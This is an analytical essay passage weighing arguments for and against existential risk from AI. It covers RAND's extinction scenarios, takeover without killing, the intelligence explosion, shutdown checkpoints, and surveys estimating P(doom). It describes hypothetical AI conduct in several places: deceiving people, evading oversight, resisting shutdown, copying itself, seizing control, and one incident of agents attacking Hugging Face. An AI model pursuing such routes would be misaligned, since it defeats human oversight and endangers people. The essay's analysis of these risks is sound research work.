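The usual reply is that a machine could use our economy instead of building its own. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 article from the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Most of them would not have to know who employed them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a legal version. Companies set up facilities where AGI can operate robots without direct human oversight,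 and employees carry out its instructions in the outside world. These companies outperform those that humans run, so their owners have good reason to keep handing control to the AGI.

A machine would also need only a decisive advantage over the people who opposed it, not unlimited power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and within three years had conquered an empire of millions, mainly by leading the empire's enemies against it. But he was also lucky that smallpox killed a large part of the population, and his allies had their own reasons to fight. An AI would need to find people with similar reasons or deceive people into helping it. Mueller's point about rivals is strongest if many systems have similar abilities, because each could help people resist the others, and much weaker if one system gets far ahead.

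### RAND's three routes to extinction

Analogies can't settle how hard it would be to kill everyone. RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined the question in detail in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

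They studied three threats that an AI might exploit. The table gives their findings from the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | RAND found no plausible way | There are too few weapons to kill everyone |
| Engineered pathogens | RAND could not rule it out | Isolated groups would survive the first outbreak |
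| Malicious geoengineering | Yes, in principle | It would have to run a huge industry and hide its purpose |

RAND expected that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear weapons, and that they would eventually repopulate the Earth. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, which could not hit everyone directly. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

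RAND also looked at how an AI might start such a war. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them, or it might break into the control systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND judged that strict safeguards make this impossible "at present", but that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in a September 2026 Scripps News article that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, which got in on a USB drive. This supports her point that software can't simply travel to such a system, but it also shows that a person can carry it in.

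RAND was more worried about pathogens. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An attacker would have to kill 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave only 4,000. RAND thought that someone could probably design pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find the remaining communities and kill them by other means. By then, the power stations and data centres it ran on would probably have lost their staff.

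Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate. RAND judged that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. This was the clearest challenge to the team's hypothesis, but the danger comes mainly from the gases themselves, and RAND could not see what an AI would contribute. A project of that size would also be very hard to conceal from the people who monitor the atmosphere.

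RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The fourth capability is probably the furthest away, since it would require robots that can run power stations, make chips and repair one another. Vermeer still thinks people could plausibly create an AI with all four, even by accident.

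### Control without killing

RAND's strict definition made the question answerable, but it excluded outcomes that safety researchers also fear, such as permanent rule by machines. The Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in its reply that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do.

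This is a good objection to using the study as general reassurance about AI, but the Dutch example is less persuasive as a guide to how easily an AI could take control. The bombing worked because a large army had already invaded and Germany could bomb other cities next. A machine would need a comparable threat, and people would have to believe that resistance was hopeless. It would also have to keep control afterwards, and the Germans needed soldiers, police and Dutch officials to do that.

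The power-seeking argument also challenges the first of RAND's four requirements. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen unless somebody intended extinction, but in this argument people die as a side effect. Soares says in the Scripps News article that AIs which wanted more computers and did not care about people would "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Humans have wiped out many species this way, by clearing forests for farmland. RAND did not study this route. It would not require intent, but it would make RAND's fourth requirement even more important, because machines would need an enormous industry that they could run and expand without human help.

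### Routes that nobody can list

Soares has a more general answer to studies like RAND's. He is less worried about an AI that takes people's nuclear weapons than about one that can "start from almost nothing" and make its own, or something more advanced. He argues that a superintelligence would think of methods that humans can't, so ruling out the known methods doesn't rule out the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory likewise accuses RAND of trying to look inside the mind of something vastly cleverer than its researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon admits that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

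Khlaaf replies that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove it wrong. If critics show that one route is blocked, a believer can always say the machine will find another. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, calls this "handwaving" in the same Scripps News article. He accepts it in casual conversation but thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence. Vermeer makes a similar criticism of forecasts. In remarks the L.A. Times quoted in 2026, he said predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The newspaper's columnist took RAND to mean that extinction can probably be ruled out, but the study's findings on pathogens and geoengineering do not go that far.

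Soares is right that people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the method. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster will lose, though nobody can say beforehand which moves will beat him. But the result is predictable because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times under fixed rules. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, and a player who starts with only a king against a full set of pieces will lose however clever she is. The argument about unknown routes shows that a list like RAND's can't be complete, but not that any unlisted route exists or that a machine could use one without energy, equipment and time.

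Parts of the claim can still be tested. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly: planning over long periods without help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Researchers can measure each of these abilities as models improve. If a model became very good at all of them, the claim would deserve more weight, even though the final step, killing everyone, remained untested.

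### A trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers have tested the assumption that AI can help untrained people do difficult laboratory work. This matters because an AI without robots would have to act through people. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, finds it easy to imagine a more strategic AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Xing answers that biological designs do not assemble themselves. The steps have to be done in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the attempt.

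*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models brought no measurable benefit on the main outcome.

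The result supports Xing, since clear instructions evidently don't replace practical skill. But with only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for the difference from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to about six in favour of the language-model group. An increase of six points would nearly double the success rate. The language-model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance.

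The trial used models from mid-2025, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. It also tested novices, while an AI with money could hire trained biologists, or deceive them about the purpose of the work. And the people in the trial were in charge and used the AI as a tool, whereas in the scenario that Larsen describes, the AI would make the plan and divide the work so that no single person understood it. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist, but it provides little evidence about a superintelligence.

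### The intelligence explosion

Many of these obstacles would matter less to a machine vastly more capable than people. Pessimists expect such a machine to arrive suddenly because of Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In the usual modern version, the improvement comes first from software, because better programs can run on existing chips and don't require a new factory.

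Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let *r* be the number of times that software capability doubles when the total research input doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that systems with twice the capability do it twice as fast. Each new doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Each doubling is therefore quicker than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

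| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |

With *r* at 2, the formula allows an unlimited number of doublings in about three and a half years. That can't happen, because programs can't become infinitely efficient. But even five or ten quick doublings might give one company's systems a large lead over everyone else's.

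Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such growth is unlikely and that anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects physical limits on energy and materials, as well as bottlenecks, since a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

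Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. By the definition above, *r* was about 5, which is high enough for an explosion if AI could supply the researchers. Growth did not accelerate because the chips did not do the research and the number of human researchers grew slowly. *r* may not be as high for AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) estimated it for several kinds of software and found values on both sides of 1, with considerable uncertainty.

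Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Suppose a tenth of the time spent on AI research goes to waiting for experiments that better software can't speed up. Even infinitely fast AI researchers could then make the whole process only ten times faster. New AI models need large training runs, and the supply of chips limits how many a company can do at once. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can answer that clever researchers would get more from each experiment, or learn more from small ones. How much more they could learn is one of the main uncertainties in the argument.

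The results of 2026 show how quickly AI can improve, but they are not enough to determine *r*. METR's time horizon doubled about eight times in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, but companies also spent far more on chips and staff over those years, so the gains might have come mostly from the extra input. The apparent shape of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year appears to improve linearly, while the length of the tasks a model can complete may appear to grow exponentially even if its underlying skill grows steadily.

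It is also hard to tell how much of a discovery is the AI's own work. The L.A. Times describes two disputes from September 2026. A mathematician questioned OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, because he and his colleagues had been working on it with OpenAI's own system. OpenAI denied plagiarism but could not rule out that data from their use had helped improve its models. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had already found the enzyme pattern that Anthropic credited to Claude, and had revealed it to Claude during their work. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. If AI still relies on people for the best ideas, people limit the pace of research and an intelligence explosion is further away. But two disputed cases can't show that it does, and even without the best ideas, an AI could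 greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments.

### Stopping along the way

Some critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but think people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and reconstruct it from statements in the press and popular books. According to the argument, people can decide not to build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". If people do build a superintelligence, they can keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, and switch it off if it becomes a threat.

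Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. In their view, only a fully automated economy would remove this protection, and society would pass many milestones before reaching one. This agrees with RAND's finding that an AI would have to survive without human maintainers. But dependence protects people only while the machine needs them, and it gives the machine a reason to encourage automation.

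Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence arrives are unpromising. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He assumed that they would notice in time, but OpenAI failed to do so when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

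However, their assessment depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Mueller's objection is that being better than people at planning does not guarantee a plan that works. Their reply also barely addresses intermediate systems, which might be dangerous enough to frighten people but not strong enough to defeat them, and whose failed attempts could be the most useful checkpoint.

Several checkpoints are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If five checkpoints each have a 30% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five fail only 0.24% of the time. But if one ability, such as hiding its intentions, lets a machine get past all of them, that chance could be close to 30%. Defences that don't depend on judging an AI's intentions are therefore especially valuable. Vermeer recommends several, including fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the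 most powerful warming gases and better surveillance for pandemics. He opposes shutting AI development down, because he doesn't want to give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Recognising one is difficult because models have sometimes gained new abilities unexpectedly, and researchers still understand little of how they work. Agreement is difficult too. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. The Los Angeles Times reported that several executives had endorsed slowing down by September 2026, but Axios noted that their companies still faced investor pressure and competition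 from rivals in China and the United States.

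## How much weight can estimates of the probability bear?

People who want AI companies to slow down often support their case with an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. This probability is nicknamed P(doom), a term that began as shorthand on internet forums and became widely known in 2023. Estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99%, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

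Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are degrees of belief. Someone who says 10% considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can rerun history to see how often the catastrophe happens, so the estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning or track record behind it.

### What a figure is conditional on

The same beliefs can produce very different estimates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance that it promptly kills everyone. She can honestly put the risk at 50% if superintelligence is built, or at 10% by 2040.

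Researchers often leave such conditions out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would come to at least 1% a year and Williams's to about 33%. Irving gave no date, so his estimate can't be converted to an annual risk.

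Estimates depend as much on the outcome in question as on the deadline. In 2023 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that AI would take over. Estimates are higher when less severe outcomes count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and extinction would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths as the million in the survey's example.

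Some people also adjust their estimates to account for other people's views. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after considering theirs. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

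### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%.

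The next edition appeared in September 2026, although its respondents had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but because people like round numbers, a small shift in opinion can produce that change. The mean rose only to 18.3%.

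A University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. The researchers invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Adding the answers about alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the total to 12% at most.

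O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and they present their own result as a corrective to talk of extinction. Their result is good evidence of what worries researchers, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone can put the long-run risk at 10% and still worry more about fraud happening now. Portfolio reports a similar pattern among the AI Impacts respondents, 83% of whom were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% who were concerned to that degree about powerful AI with badly set goals.

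Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, about 10%. He did not ask them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so the first figure is a weak endorsement. Many respondents did not know basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

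Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people may also read the research because they already fear AI. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

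### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on questions such as elections and wars. The participants exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Excluding a few people who said exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

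The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, they had barely changed their estimates. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether people would have time to prevent it.

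The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, use more specific questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round from May and June 2026 that covered harms of different sizes, and in which respondents often had to assume a particular speed of AI progress. This separates how fast AI will improve from how dangerous it would be at that speed, two judgements that a single P(doom) combines.

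### How selection and wording move the answers

People who choose to attend a discussion of extinction tend to be more worried than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard using almost the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. Organisers of a 2026 summit on existential security also surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The table compares the groups.

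| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded | None | 40–60% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
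| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction only | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction only | 2100 | 0.38% |

The figures differ partly because the questions do, but no small change of wording is likely to explain a hundredfold difference.

Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to answer AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%. This is strong evidence that committed pessimists did not produce the result, but it also makes the result less informative. If people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, 5% may just be what many of them say when they mean "unlikely, but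 I can't rule it out".

A median leaves out people who refuse to give a number. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

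Wording can produce contradictions. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the same outcome from any AI advances. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098, although occupations are made up of tasks.

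Reports of a forecast can introduce errors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario and then corrected it. An expected share of panellists can differ greatly from a probability. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but every expert would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

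Sources can also agree without being independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The models' typical answer matches the researchers' latest median, but the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their answers but widened their uncertainty.

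### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can usually justify a probability in one of three ways, and they think all three fail here.

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but extinction by AI has no such reference class. The estimate therefore depends largely on which substitute is used. No new technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a probability near zero, but humans have driven many less capable species to extinction, and that comparison suggests a high one. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction.

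Astronomers can calculate the risk from a known asteroid because the laws of motion are well tested, but nobody has a comparably tested theory of how advanced AI will behave. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities he assigns to six premises. This makes his reasoning easy to inspect, but each probability is still a personal judgement.

The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's own record. Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two and resembled earlier events, so their accuracy may not carry over to extinction. Very small probabilities are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives 0.01%. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so a hundred uneventful outcomes would be only weak evidence against her, even though her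 estimates are a hundred times higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political objection. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on intuition doesn't provide any. Anyone who accepts this argument should distrust very low estimates as much as high ones, because LeCun has no better reference class for his low estimate than Yampolskiy has for his high one.

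### Guesses that nobody can avoid

AI Impacts accepts that its figures are rough and probably not reliable forecasts, but answers that "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future". Suppose a safety rule would cost $20 billion and cut the risk that everyone dies by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 40,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a number.

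This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ignoring the estimates is neutral, but it doesn't show that a survey median is the right number to use. The calculation also depends on a second guess, that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, which may be the weaker of the two. The surveys are most useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, a modest use that AI Impacts also mentions.

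### What wrong forecasts of AI progress show

Defenders of higher estimates also point out that forecasters have underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at only about 30%. OpenAI claims to have solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the claim holds up, the solution came 14 years before 2040.

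A forecaster who expected AI to improve slowly may have put too low a probability on anyone building a dangerous system by 2100. This error can explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would double her estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap must come from what people expect such AI to do and whether they expect others to stop it, and an AI system's medal in mathematics is weak evidence about either.

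Researchers' answers suggest that their estimates of the risk are only loosely connected to their forecasts of AI progress. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The institute that ran the tournament also found little sign that participants who were more accurate about near-term events held different views about extinction from those who were less accurate.

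Less directly, a forecaster who expected slow progress because the world usually changes slowly may dismiss extinction for the same reason, and that reasoning has now failed several times. Faster progress also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions will have decades to adapt. Both are reasons to raise a very low estimate, but neither shows by how much.

### Acting without an agreed number

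Governments can often choose a policy without settling on one probability, by asking which policies make sense across a range. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 10,000 units of value. Independent testing of AI models costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, while a long ban on training more advanced models costs 100 units and cuts it by 60%. Testing is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.1%, but the ban is better than testing only if the probability is above about 2%. The superforecasters at 0.38% and the experts at 3% should both support testing, and only the experts should prefer the ban. These costs and effects are invented, and real ones would be uncertain too, but the example shows why cheap measures need much less agreement about the risk than expensive ones.

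In the AI Impacts survey of late 2024, 72% of researchers wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents were divided about speed, with 34% most optimistic about faster global development over the next five years, 29% about the current pace and 34% about a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of the summer, or the two surveys may have asked different people different questions.

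Surveys can also ask how much risk people are willing to accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that in a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, most national security experts judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. Two respondents could give that answer with quite different probabilities in mind. The answer still depends on each respondent's own guess about the risk, but it also reveals a value judgment that a P(doom) does not.

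A government can combine cheap measures with warning signs that would justify stronger ones. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence would reassure the others, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. A government that waited for such evidence to produce agreement about the probability would probably wait too long. It could instead decide in advance what to do if testers found these abilities, such as requiring stronger security or stopping a training run. People with very different estimates could accept the same plan.

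## Does the existential agenda crowd out other risks?

Even a plan that everyone could accept would take money and officials' time, and many critics think the fear of extinction already takes too much of both. Their complaint combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- AI safety research is narrow, because it concentrates on superintelligence and neglects ordinary failures and social harm.
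- The people who do the research form a closed community.
- Their warnings draw attention and money away from harm that AI does now.

The range of topics a field covers doesn't determine whether it crowds out other work. A field could publish only papers on extinction without taking anything from anyone else, and a varied and open field could still dominate the news.

### Two reviews with opposite results

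Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the field is broad and deals mostly with practical problems in present systems. They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI system will let people correct it.

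Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 papers and formed nearly the opposite impression. They looked for any discussion of what an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, server farms, investment and a favourable political climate, and found almost none. Exceptions included Thorstad's paper on the singularity hypothesis, which discusses limits on energy and materials, and another that compared a runaway AI to an economy run by large corporations.

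Both groups searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic publications. The table shows what they looked for.

| | Review of AI safety | Review of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms, combined with terms for AI | Words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" | "Existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "human extinction" and similar phrases |
| Date of search | November 2023 | September 2024 |
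| Papers found, without duplicates | 2,783, including 117 traced from 11 influential works | 188 (233 with duplicates) |
| Papers kept | 383 | 81 |
| Main condition for keeping a paper | It gives a need for safe AI algorithms as a motive | It deals mainly with existential risk and AI's part in it |

The search terms explain most of the difference. A paper on keeping an image classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong will probably use the word "robust" but not the phrase "human extinction". A philosophy paper on whether a superintelligence would spare humanity may use "human extinction" but not "robust". Suppose a library holds 1,000 papers on the dangers of AI, 950 of them about reliability and 50 about extinction. Someone who searches for "robust" will conclude that the field is practical, and someone who searches for "human extinction" will conclude that it is concerned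 with little else, but neither will learn the proportion of each kind of paper.

To measure the proportion, researchers would first have to agree on which papers count as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The paper on wrong labels would then count, and so would most of AI ethics. But they argue that this definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about it. The dispute over whether the field is too narrow is therefore partly about which work belongs to it.

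The databases also leave out much of what people who fear extinction write. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they covered few preprints and no online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are central to parts of the field. Their result is good evidence that many engineers work on safety without thinking about extinction, but weaker evidence about researchers who do think about it. Bareis and colleagues have a better sample for studying those researchers. At least two of them read each paper, though their "almost none" is a judgement, not a count. They also searched too early to include *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is almost entirely about economic and political conditions.

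*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote the broader review, supports a different version of the charge. It compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. Methods that give affected people a part in designing a system were almost entirely absent from the safety papers, which also paid much less attention to AI's effects on workers and the environment. AI safety covers many technical problems, but mostly with technical methods, much as the critics who want a sociotechnical approach say. The charge of narrowness is well supported against the literature on extinction and against the wider field's methods, but not against the range of risks the wider field studies.

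### Who writes papers with whom

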